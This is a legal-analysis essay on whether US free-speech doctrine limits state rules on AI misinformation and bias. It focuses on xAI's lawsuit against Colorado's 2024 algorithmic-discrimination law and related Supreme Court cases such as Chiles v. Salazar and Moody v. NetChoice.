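# AI Rules on Misinformation, Manipulation and Bias: Where Safety Regulation Becomes Viewpoint Control

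## How free-speech law tells a safety rule from a rule about opinions

In April 2026 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over a state law on automated decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) says the law requires technology companies to set up safeguards against discrimination by automated tools in hiring and some other decisions. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes it as an order to make Grok promote the state's opinions, particularly on racial justice.

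Governments now regulate AI systems in the name of preventing deception, manipulation, misinformation and discrimination. Critics on the left and right say that some of these rules let officials choose which views a model may express. In the United States, the argument is about the First Amendment, which forbids governments, but not private companies, to abridge the freedom of speech. A company therefore does not violate the First Amendment by training its chatbot to favor one political party, but a state very likely does if it orders the company to do so.

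### Conduct, content and viewpoint

Whether a rule regulates conduct or speech depends largely on what an official must examine to decide that someone broke it. If a state forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, and an employer uses a model to do so, the official looks at who got the job and why. Even if the model wrote a paragraph about each candidate, the offense is the rejection, so the law regulates conduct. If such a law burdens no speech, a court asks only whether it is rationally related to a legitimate public purpose ("rational-basis review"), and nearly every law passes. If it incidentally burdens some expression, the usual test is intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important state interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that fits that interest reasonably well. Hiring is one of the Supreme Court's standard examples. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*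 (2011), the Court said that a ban on race-based hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and that this does not make the ban a speech law.

Suppose the state orders chatbots to refuse all questions about candidates in the month before an election. Nobody can enforce that order without reading the answers, so it is a content-based rule, even though it takes no side. By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, a test few laws survive. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

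A rule that let a chatbot defend affirmative action but fined the developer whenever it criticized affirmative action would penalize speech based on the opinion expressed. Lawyers call this viewpoint discrimination, and it is the most suspect kind of speech rule in US law.

The Supreme Court's most recent full statement of this scheme is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to practice "conversion therapy" on minors, which the statute defined to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. The statute expressly allowed counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist a client who was undergoing gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with clients, asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case goes on. She could sue before being penalized because the courts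 accepted that a credible threat of enforcement was already deterring her from speaking. Companies can challenge AI laws before anyone has applied them for the same reason.

The lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional treatment that only incidentally affected speech, and had applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Gorsuch reasoned for the majority that the test is whether a law governs speech in the case at hand, even if it mostly governs conduct, and Chiles did nothing but speak. A burden on speech counts as incidental only if the words are tied to a separately unlawful act, as when someone advertises contraband, or if the state restricts an expressive act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's ban fit neither description, and it let counselors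 speak on only one side of a contested question.

The Court reversed the appeals court and sent the case back to be decided under a stricter test. It did not strike the law down, though SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong sign that the ban will fail that test. Chiles had never challenged the ban on physical interventions.

Justice Jackson, dissenting alone, argued that states have always regulated medical care, that talk therapy is medical care, and that Colorado had followed a broad professional consensus that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful. The majority's best answer was that the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, so by the same reasoning a state of that era could have punished counselors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. An agency that regulates chatbot answers about medicine, elections or race will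 also want to cite an expert consensus.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but cautioned that a law based on content that favored no view would raise "a different and more difficult question." That caution may matter more for AI than the holding does. The Court has often relaxed its test for such laws when it saw no realistic chance that the government was suppressing ideas, and Kagan cites its 2024 ruling on a trademark restriction as an example. So a legislature that manages to write a rule about chatbot content without favoring an opinion still has a real argument, at least with some justices.

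It is less clear how far *Chiles* applies to a hiring tool. The counselor's conversations in that case led to nothing unlawful, but a model's written assessment of a job applicant may be the means by which an employer discriminates. Such an assessment looks more like an advertisement for contraband than like counseling. Still, a state cannot win by calling a chatbot's political answers "product safety" or "algorithmic discrimination," because the Court was emphatic that labels do not turn speech into something else.

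### When the state may punish a falsehood

Some speech loses most of its protection because a long legal tradition treats it as harmful. Fraud is a lie about something material, told to make another person rely on it, that harms them when they do. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and public figures who sue must also show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Incitement is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Commercial speech, mostly advertising, gets moderate protection if it is truthful and none if it misleads.

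Falsity alone does not put speech on that list. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting about having received the Medal of Honor. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. The government argued that the old laws against fraud and defamation implied a general power over false statements. Six justices voted against the law, though no opinion won a majority. Fraud and defamation require a victim, an injury and usually a guilty state of mind, as well as a false statement. The Stolen Valor Act had none of these additional requirements, and a power to punish any lie the government cared about would have had no obvious limit. Congress then rewrote the statute to cover people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible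 benefit, which brought it back within the tradition of fraud law.

The Supreme Court relied on *Alvarez* again in *Chiles*. Colorado had argued that because malpractice suits already punish bad advice, the state could punish it directly. The majority replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and trace it to a breach of duty, which leaves room for honest speech. Under Colorado's law, it said, a counselor could lose a license for expressing a view.

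A state can make a company pay when its chatbot defames someone or when the company lies about what the chatbot can do, but it has a much harder time imposing a general duty to be accurate. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, three US digital-rights groups argued that an accuracy standard is content-based because nobody can apply it without examining what the system said (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). That seems right. The groups also argued that even an evenly applied accuracy or neutrality standard discriminates by viewpoint, since it stops developers from building systems with a perspective of their own. This second claim defines viewpoint discrimination more broadly than Justice Kagan's concurrence would, and a court could accept the first claim without it.

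Even within the unprotected categories, the government may not favor some opinions over others. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down an ordinance against certain "fighting words," insults likely to provoke a brawl, because the city had singled out some insults for the opinions they expressed. Similarly, a state may let people sue over defamatory chatbot output, but it may not limit those suits to output that defames members of the governing party.

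### Speech that the government requires

The First Amendment also restricts compelled speech, in which the government requires people to say something they would not otherwise say. In the classic cases, the Supreme Court held in 1943 that a public school could not force children to salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on a license plate. Courts start with strict scrutiny because such requirements dictate content.

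Taken literally, that would put warning labels and ingredient lists in doubt, so the Court applies a looser test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some commercial disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to add that fact because it was purely factual and uncontroversial, concerned the terms of his own service, and corrected a misleading impression without burdening him much.

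*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows that a required statement can be true and still fall outside that exception. California required certain clinics that counsel pregnant women against abortion to post an accurate notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice advertised the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is one of the most controversial subjects in American life.

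For AI, the line falls roughly between requiring a company to disclose facts and requiring it to confess a fault. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think that a law could perhaps require a developer to disclose its training sources, or the text of the standing instructions it gives a model. That text already exists, and publishing it commits the company to no opinion. The groups regard a required notice that the company has put ideology ahead of accuracy as a forced profession of belief. Test scores fall somewhere in between, because a score is a number, but research on AI benchmarks has found that many do not reliably measure what they are supposed to. The groups doubt that a mandate to publish scores would be legally safe today. They also concede that courts have not settled how far *Zauderer* extends. Courts may apply a test as lenient as rational-basis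 review to disclosures that form part of a wider regulatory scheme not mainly concerned with speech, but they apply a much stricter test to disclosures they find inseparable from protected expression.

### Where a developer shapes an answer

Any rule about what a chatbot says has to regulate something the developer does. xAI describes the possibilities at length, and its technical account is standard. But the company has a motive to call every step editorial judgment, which the Constitution protects.

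It begins with data selection, when people decide which documents to train a large language model on and which to throw out. The model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next fragment of text across this enormous collection, and it stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights.

The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In one method, developers write or approve model answers to sample questions and train the system to imitate them. Someone must therefore decide what a good answer to "Does climate change increase wildfire frequency?" looks like. In another, the system produces several answers, human raters or a second model rank them according to written guidelines, and training rewards the kind that ranks higher. xAI's illustration is a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and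 picks training examples until the model names the local star, and not Denver's, as the best basketball player. (The complaint pictures this as raising a single number from 0.3 to 0.9. Real models spread such an association over a great many weights.)

After training, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. In one for Grok 4.1, the developer told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Finally, separate software called a filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks content such as a stranger's phone number or instructions for a bomb.

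Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which have no chatbot to defend, agree with xAI's central point that post-training always involves choices about values. A regulator therefore has no neutral model to restore. Outsiders can inspect some stages more easily than others. An official can read a system prompt but mostly has to infer the effects of post-training from the model's answers, because those effects are spread across the weights.

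### Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment applies to chatbots, but courts have decided less about that than either side suggests in its briefs.

The nearest Supreme Court authority is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The majority said that a platform is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it compiles and orders other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined the laws' full range of applications. It did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett asked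 whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful.

Lower courts are already finding limits to First Amendment protection. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's scathing review, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court treated blocking speech as protected and recommending speech as unprotected. If that distinction lasts, it will be hard to apply to chatbots, because a filter resembles blocking, but an answer the model composes is neither a blocked post nor a recommended one.

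The best-known chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, it compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the First Amendment covers. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. But FIRE, a free-speech group that objects to the ruling, quotes her in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* as "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech.

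The law firm's title overstates the decision. The judge left the matter open at an early stage, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more fairly calls the decision a "punt." Claims that the chatbot was a defectively designed product went forward. The parties settled in January 2026, as *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts the ruling with a Georgia state court's earlier suggestion that chatbot output could be expressive speech. The dispute continues in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

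Commentators mostly avoid the question of whether a machine can have rights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the model as a tool with no speech rights of its own, but think the First Amendment likely covers text that people use it to create. They also think the Amendment likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would leave post-training more exposed to regulation than the digital-rights groups believe. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and considers this a sign that the doctrine has lost touch with its democratic purpose. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected both extremes and said that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive.

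For rules about opinions, the part of *Garcia* about users' rights may matter most, because people have a right to receive information whether or not its source has rights. A state that forbade chatbots to criticize its governor would be restricting what readers may learn, and it is hard to imagine a court upholding the ban because a machine had written the criticism. But a court can allow a claim that a product drove a child to suicide without giving officials any say over political content.

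### Three questions for any AI rule

The first question about a rule is what triggers liability. The trigger may be an act such as refusing to hire someone, a proven injury such as a ruined reputation, a false claim about the product, or only the content of an AI system's answer. A rule is harder to defend the closer its trigger is to that content.

It also matters who judges the speech. An official who decides whether a model is "accurate," "balanced" or "biased" has far more room to punish an opinion than a jury that must find a knowing lie and a measurable loss. A developer who cannot predict the official's decision will avoid the subject. The official may not need a formal power to punish. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The lists had no legal force, but police officers followed up, distributors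 pulled the books, and the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

The last question is whether the rule takes a side. Sometimes this is clear from the text, as it was in Colorado's counseling law, which permitted one kind of advice and forbade its opposite. A neutrally worded rule can also take a side in practice if the enforcer pursues only developers whose models lean toward views it dislikes. To show that, a challenger needs evidence of whom the enforcer pursued, whom it left alone, and why.

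## Colorado's 2024 bias law and xAI's free-speech lawsuit

xAI says that Colorado's AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, favors one viewpoint in its text, as the state's counseling ban did. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, less than a month before the legislative session ended, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations." Democrats in the legislature promoted it as the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026, and changed nothing else. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect.

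No court has ruled on the merits. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, updated on November 16, 2026, lists no decision on the law's constitutionality and no formal answer from Colorado. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on xAI's side, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported, and the parties agreed to suspend enforcement. Colorado has since narrowed the law, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes, so xAI's 75-page complaint challenges the earlier version. The complaint's free-speech argument would still apply to any state that orders developers to guard against biased decisions.

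### What the 2024 law required

Nearly everything in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) depends on its definition of "algorithmic discrimination." The term applies when the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age, disability, religion or limited proficiency in English.

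The "treatment" half, usually called disparate treatment in law, means treating people differently because of such a trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice produces worse outcomes for a protected group, even if no one intended it. An employer who tells a model to mark down women engages in disparate treatment. If the model instead marks down applicants for gaps in their work history, and mothers have more gaps than fathers, the employer may face a disparate-impact claim.

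The word "unlawful" is important here. Under federal employment law, an unequal outcome is not automatically illegal, because the employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. If Colorado's definition borrows rules like that one, it forbids no new outcomes and only makes the company that builds the tool share responsibility for outcomes that were already illegal. That seems the more natural reading, but the text leaves some doubt, because the definition lists its own traits before adding any others that state or federal law protects. A purely borrowed definition would not need that list.

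xAI quotes the word several times but gives it little work to do. At one point it describes the law as a duty to keep models from generating content that "could result in disparate impact," with no mention of whether the impact would be illegal.

The drafting history does not settle the point. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) would have covered any condition in which a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. The final definition refers to an actual result, but the duties based on it still concern risks.

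Those duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets a job, schooling, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service.

Most of the law's duties fell on "deployers," the employers, banks and landlords that use such a system. They had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact every year, and tell people when AI was helping to make a decision about them. Anyone who got an adverse decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. xAI considers itself only a "developer," so its suit does not challenge those rules.

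A developer had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses." The law presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it met the other requirements in the same section, most of which concerned documentation, and any rules the attorney general added. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

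Developers were to give deployers a summary of the kinds of training data used, the known risks of algorithmic discrimination, an account of how they had tested for and addressed those risks, and instructions for proper use. They were also to post a statement on their websites describing the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risks of discrimination. Developers were to notify the attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days if their own testing showed that a deployed system had caused algorithmic discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or if a deployer sent them a credible report that the system had caused it. They could withhold trade secrets.

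Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a violation carried a $20,000 penalty. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing and otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework, according to the Colorado General Assembly's last printed version of the bill before enrollment.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination also exempted offering or using a system for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI attacks this exemption harder than any other part of the law.

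### Building Grok as an act of expression

xAI begins its First Amendment argument with the claim that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. It compares itself to the designers of video games, to search engines, and to the social media platforms in *Moody*. For evidence it points to how differently rival models behave. Google's Gemini once drew popes and 1940s German soldiers as people of various ethnicities, and xAI knows of no report that Grok has done the same.

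Some of this evidence is weak. xAI cites a blogger who told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, then asked them to answer "walk" or "drive." Grok answered "drive" and the other three answered "walk," which xAI takes as a sign of "eco-bias." A simpler explanation is that the other three missed that he had to bring the car. Chatbots' answers can differ because some chatbots are worse at reasoning, not only because they express different opinions.

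Still, the basic claim is plausible for much of post-training, though less so for "every" choice. A developer who trains a model to stop misreading dates on résumés has made a choice about its output, but it would be odd to call that choice a message.

xAI also has to describe Grok in two rather different ways. To show that the law threatens it at all, it must plead that Grok is a high-risk system because customers use it for decisions about jobs, credit and health care. To win on free speech, it must present the same product as something like a newspaper. Both descriptions can be true of a general-purpose model, so the case should depend on which use the law regulates. Yet the complaint calls the particulars of Grok's design and functioning "irrelevant to this lawsuit." That is a risky position after *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court insisted on knowing what a challenged law actually covers.

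### Whether the duty changes what Grok says

Next, xAI argues that it could not exercise reasonable care without changing Grok's output. It describes techniques from the research literature for reducing bias. A developer can add training data so that every sentence like "he worked as an engineer" has a matching "she worked as an engineer." It can also rewrite the system prompt, use reinforcement learning to train away biased answers, or suppress the internal components that contribute most to them. xAI says that every technique for meeting the duty requires altering the training data, the fine-tuning or the model's internal workings, and would make Grok promote Colorado's views on fairness.

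The law did not name any of these techniques, and a developer could take care in other ways. It could test the model on sample applications, warn customers about the results, and tell them not to let the model rank people unsupervised. It could also prohibit some uses by contract. xAI already does this for its consumer chatbot, whose terms of service forbid "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, employment, housing and similar matters. Its terms for business customers contain no such express ban. Since the duty covered only "intended and contracted uses," adding one would have put xAI largely outside the law without changing Grok's answers. xAI would also have lost customers, and the complaint says it is seeking more of them in lending, insurance and housing, but that is a burden on the company's sales rather than its speech.

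xAI has a fair reply, which is that the law asked developers to describe the measures they had taken to reduce bias. A developer who wrote "none" would be inviting a lawsuit. So there was some pressure to change the model, and the question is which answers that pressure could reach.

In its complaint, xAI treats the law's reach as almost unlimited. It relies on a clause under which a "substantial factor" includes "any use" of an AI system to "generate any content" that someone then uses as a basis for a consequential decision. Much of the law best fits predictive systems, such as credit scores and applicant rankings. But the text lists content alongside decisions, predictions and recommendations, so it also covers a chatbot that writes about job applicants.

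xAI's reading goes wrong in the other direction. The clause covers content "concerning a consumer" that someone uses to make a decision concerning that same consumer, and a consumer is an individual Colorado resident.

Suppose an accounting firm in Denver uses the business version of Grok to summarize 300 résumés for a payroll job. The manager reads only the summaries and interviews ten people. Grok tends to describe career breaks as an unstable work history, and the firm rejects women who took maternity leave more often than men with similar records. Each summary describes a particular Colorado resident, and the manager uses it to make an employment decision. xAI lists screening and summarizing résumés among Grok's uses. The law applies, and if the rejections are illegal and the problem was foreseeable, xAI must show that it took reasonable care. An official investigating would look at who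 got interviews, why, and what testing xAI had done, and would treat the summaries as evidence, much like an interviewer's notes.

Suppose a student in Boulder asks Grok why Black and white Americans have different average incomes. Grok might emphasize present-day discrimination, family structure, schooling or the legacy of slavery. The answer isn't about a particular person, and nobody gets or loses a job because of it, so xAI has no obligation to the state under this law, whichever explanation Grok emphasizes.

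In an intermediate case, the payroll manager might ask Grok the student's question before reading the résumés and be swayed by the answer. The second, looser half of the definition of "substantial factor" covers anything AI-generated that assists in a consequential decision and could alter its outcome. A determined attorney general might argue that Grok's answer qualifies. That argument should fail because xAI did not contract to supply general answers about inequality for hiring, though the law's wording could have been clearer.

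The Colorado General Assembly's definition of high-risk systems excluded technology that talks with consumers in natural language to give information or answer questions, if the provider's use policy prohibits "discriminatory or harmful" content. The exclusion ends once the chatbot becomes a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so it logically adds nothing, because a chatbot that only answers questions was never high-risk. If the exclusion did have an effect, the use-policy condition would trouble a court, since a company must adopt a speech code to qualify. The exclusion is still good evidence that legislators were trying to leave question-answering chatbots alone. They also removed requirements in the original bill that developers of general-purpose models disclose their key design choices, the rationale for them, and what the model was designed to optimize for.

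Another section states that the law imposes no obligation that adversely affects anyone's freedom of speech (FindLaw, 2025). Such a clause cannot save an otherwise unconstitutional law, because it leaves each developer to guess which duties the Constitution has removed. But it would give a judge a reason to prefer a narrow reading of the law over a broad one. xAI discusses neither this clause nor the chatbot exclusion in its complaint.

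xAI's remaining argument is technical and serious. The same weights produce both the résumé summary and the answer about racial inequality, so if fixing the summaries required retraining the whole model, a duty about hiring could change what Grok tells the student. An instruction given to the model only when it reads résumés should not affect its other answers, but rebalancing its training data might. The complaint offers no evidence about how a fix would affect other answers, and its statement that Grok's particulars are irrelevant will not help xAI's case.

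### The exemption for diversity

xAI's last step is that the law prefers one view to another. It argues first that the law is content-based, because a developer owes no duty when Grok writes about protein folding or computer code but does when Grok writes about applications for jobs, schools, credit or housing. This confuses a topic with a decision. The résumé summary and an essay on the history of hiring are both about employment, and the law covers only the summary.

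xAI says Colorado prohibited disparities it dislikes but allowed ones it likes by exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The company calls this "textbook viewpoint discrimination."

The exemption covers only a system offered or used for the sole purpose of expanding a pool. That is narrower than xAI's complaint suggests when it claims that a developer could escape liability by building a model meant to increase diversity. An employer that uses AI to decide where to advertise, so that more Black engineers apply, clearly qualifies. An employer that uses AI to choose among applicants does not clearly qualify, because that does not expand the pool. Grok as a general product could not qualify, since xAI does not sell it for one purpose.

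The worry has some basis. The exemption mentions customers and participants as well as applicants, and a lender that approves more loans for a favored group has arguably expanded its pool of customers. If a court accepted that argument, the exemption would protect preferences as well as outreach.

Even then, the law would be taking a side about what businesses may do, as every antidiscrimination law does. A developer could train its model to denounce or praise diversity programs without gaining or losing anything under this law. In *Chiles*, by contrast, the counselor's license depended on which opinion she expressed to a client. xAI's complaint about the exemption fits best under its equal-protection claim that the state may not favor racial preferences. That claim could succeed even if the speech claim fails.

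Even if a court found the exemption unconstitutional under the First Amendment, it could leave the rest of the law in place. xAI cites *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) to show that the law is content-based. That case concerned a federal ban on robocalls with an exception for collecting government debts. The Supreme Court found the exception unconstitutional, removed it, and left the ban in force for everyone. If a court did the same here, xAI would win its strongest point but still be subject to the duty.

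### Parades, wedding websites and help-wanted columns

xAI relies above all on two Supreme Court cases in which an antidiscrimination law lost to the First Amendment. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), Massachusetts courts had ordered the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to let a gay-rights group march under its own banner. The Court held unanimously that a parade is expression and that the state could not make its organizers carry a message they did not want. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a Colorado web designer, Lorie Smith, wanted to sell wedding websites but not to make them for same-sex weddings. The Court ruled for her, six to three. The state had agreed that her websites would be expressive and that she would gladly serve gay clients on other projects, so the dispute was only about the message.

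These cases establish that a speaker can win against a bias law when a state applies it directly to the speaker's expression, even if the speaker sells that expression. If Colorado ordered xAI to make Grok explain racial inequality in the state's preferred way, *Hurley* and *303 Creative* would probably decide the case.

A different line of cases covers words that help carry out a discriminatory act. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), a newspaper had sorted its help-wanted ads into columns for men and for women. The city prohibited sex discrimination in most hiring and prohibited others from aiding it. The newspaper argued, as xAI does now, that it was exercising editorial judgment. The Supreme Court upheld the order against the newspaper, five to four, because the columns helped employers do something illegal. It added that the newspaper remained free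 to argue in print that sex preferences in hiring were right.

This is the closest precedent for the résumé tool, since the newspaper, like a developer, supplied a service that other people used to discriminate. But the preference was explicit in the newspaper's headings, while a biased summary may look harmless until somebody compares hundreds of them. The newspaper could also drop its columns without changing its editorials, while a developer may find it harder to remove bias without changing the model's other output.

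*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) also helps the state. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and complained that they would have to send emails and post notices for the recruiters. The Court held unanimously that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that the emails were incidental to that conduct. The Court first used its example of the "White Applicants Only" sign in this case and repeated it in *Sorrell*.

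*Sorrell* supports both sides, though. The example appears in an opinion that struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribe, for use in marketing. Vermont had argued that such data were just a commodity, and the Court replied that creating and sharing information is speech. xAI could use that reasoning to argue that a résumé summary is speech even though a business bought it for a practical purpose. A court could agree and still let the state act, on the ground *Chiles* left open, that the words are tied to a separately unlawful act. That requires the act to be unlawful under some other rule, so much depends on the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition. If it means what it seems to mean, the résumé case belongs with *Pittsburgh Press*. If the state could penalize a developer over disparities that no other law prohibits, xAI's position would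 be much stronger.

The timing of liability is a weakness for Colorado on either reading. The law required reasonable care against risks, so the attorney general could in theory sue a careless developer before any applicant had lost a job. Governments often regulate products such as ladders and drugs this way. But *Alvarez* and *Chiles* both stressed that the state needs to show an injury when it punishes speech, and a judge who saw the summaries as speech would look for evidence that someone had been hurt.

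If strict scrutiny did apply, xAI would probably win. The company says the law covers trivial uses, such as a spreadsheet listing clerkship applicants' law schools and grades. The exclusions for spreadsheets and for systems meant for a "narrow procedural task" might answer that objection, but Grok is not meant for narrow tasks. xAI also says that existing civil rights laws are a less restrictive alternative, but its complaint contradicts itself about what those laws do. In the free-speech section, xAI praises them for targeting intentional discrimination "with precision," but in the interstate commerce section it says they already prohibit "discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. If the second statement is right, the law was already concerned with outcomes before Colorado acted.

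### Users, disclosures and vagueness

xAI makes a separate claim for the people who use Grok. Because the First Amendment protects the right to receive ideas, it argues, the law would injure users by giving them a diluted Grok in place of its candid analyses and statistically accurate explanations. The legal premise is sound. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda, although the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights of their own. But the claim is only as good as xAI's account of what the law covers. The student in Boulder has a strong right to an uncensored answer, and the law did not touch that answer. The accounting firm is the one receiving the summaries, and its interest in getting them unaltered is weaker if it uses them to reject people illegally.

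xAI's challenge to the disclosure rules may be the stronger part of its suit. The company argues that the required statements are neither commercial speech nor "purely factual and uncontroversial," so the lenient *Zauderer* test does not apply. A developer must use the state's definition of algorithmic discrimination, including its exemption, when describing its risks. Scholars have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness and disagree about which is right. xAI also cites a 2025 ruling against Colorado from the same federal district, which it reads as applying strict scrutiny to required statements about a product's risks.

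A court could uphold some of the rules and strike down others. A summary of the kinds of training data is factual information about the product. So is an account of the tests a company ran, even if experts would dispute the choice of test, because the company is reporting its own method and not endorsing anyone else's. The 90-day notice is harder to defend. It requires a company to tell the attorney general and its own customers that its product has caused, or probably has caused, algorithmic discrimination, which is close to a confession in the state's own terms. Colorado could compare the notice to the defect reports that manufacturers send to safety regulators.

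xAI suggests that the state could test the models itself and publish the results, which would require no company to say anything. That would reveal how Grok treats sample résumés. It would not reveal what xAI knows about its training data or about how its customers use the product.

xAI says the law is too vague to give fair notice of what it prohibits. The company asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether the term covers Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also asks whose perception counts when the law protects a "perceived" trait, how careful "reasonable care" is, and how general a "general statement" must be.

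Some of these questions have ordinary answers. Courts have long applied the reasonable care standard to drivers and doctors in negligence cases. At least one question rests on a misreading. xAI asks whether a single consumer's complaint could trigger the duty to notify the attorney general, but the statute counts only a credible report "from a deployer." The questions about "diversity" and "historical discrimination" are stronger, because the law defined neither term. But both terms appear only in an exemption, so the uncertainty mostly hurts a company that wants to rely on that exemption.

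The more serious problem is that the attorney general would have both filled in the law's gaps and enforced it. He could write the rules, choose which risk-management frameworks counted, demand a company's documents and decide whom to sue. xAI warns that he could use those powers against political opponents. A court would have made the final decision on whether a developer had been careful, and no attorney general ever enforced the law, so there is no enforcement record to check for favoritism. But a developer with unpopular politics could reasonably worry about it, and detailed rules adopted in advance would have been the obvious remedy.

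The suit makes six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Two concern speech, one concerns vagueness and one concerns equal protection. In the other two, xAI argues that Colorado is regulating business outside its borders and burdening interstate commerce.

### What supporters and critics said

The law's own backers soon had doubts about it. In June 2024 Rodriguez joined Polis and Attorney General Philip Weiser in a statement promising to revise it, and in August 2025 Weiser, who is now the defendant, said it was "really problematic" and "needs to be fixed." xAI quotes these remarks at length, but most of them concerned the cost to business and the trouble of having 50 different state laws, so they give little support to a First Amendment claim. Polis came closest to supporting one when he objected that the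 law regulated results "regardless of intent." But that is an objection to disparate-impact liability, and someone can hold it without thinking that the law controls opinions.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued in a guide to the law that Colorado should strengthen it, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The group emphasized that people rejected by an AI system would get an explanation, and that companies would not have to publish their source code or training data. The group and xAI seem to be describing different statutes largely because the group treats the law as regulating decisions, while xAI treats it as regulating speech.

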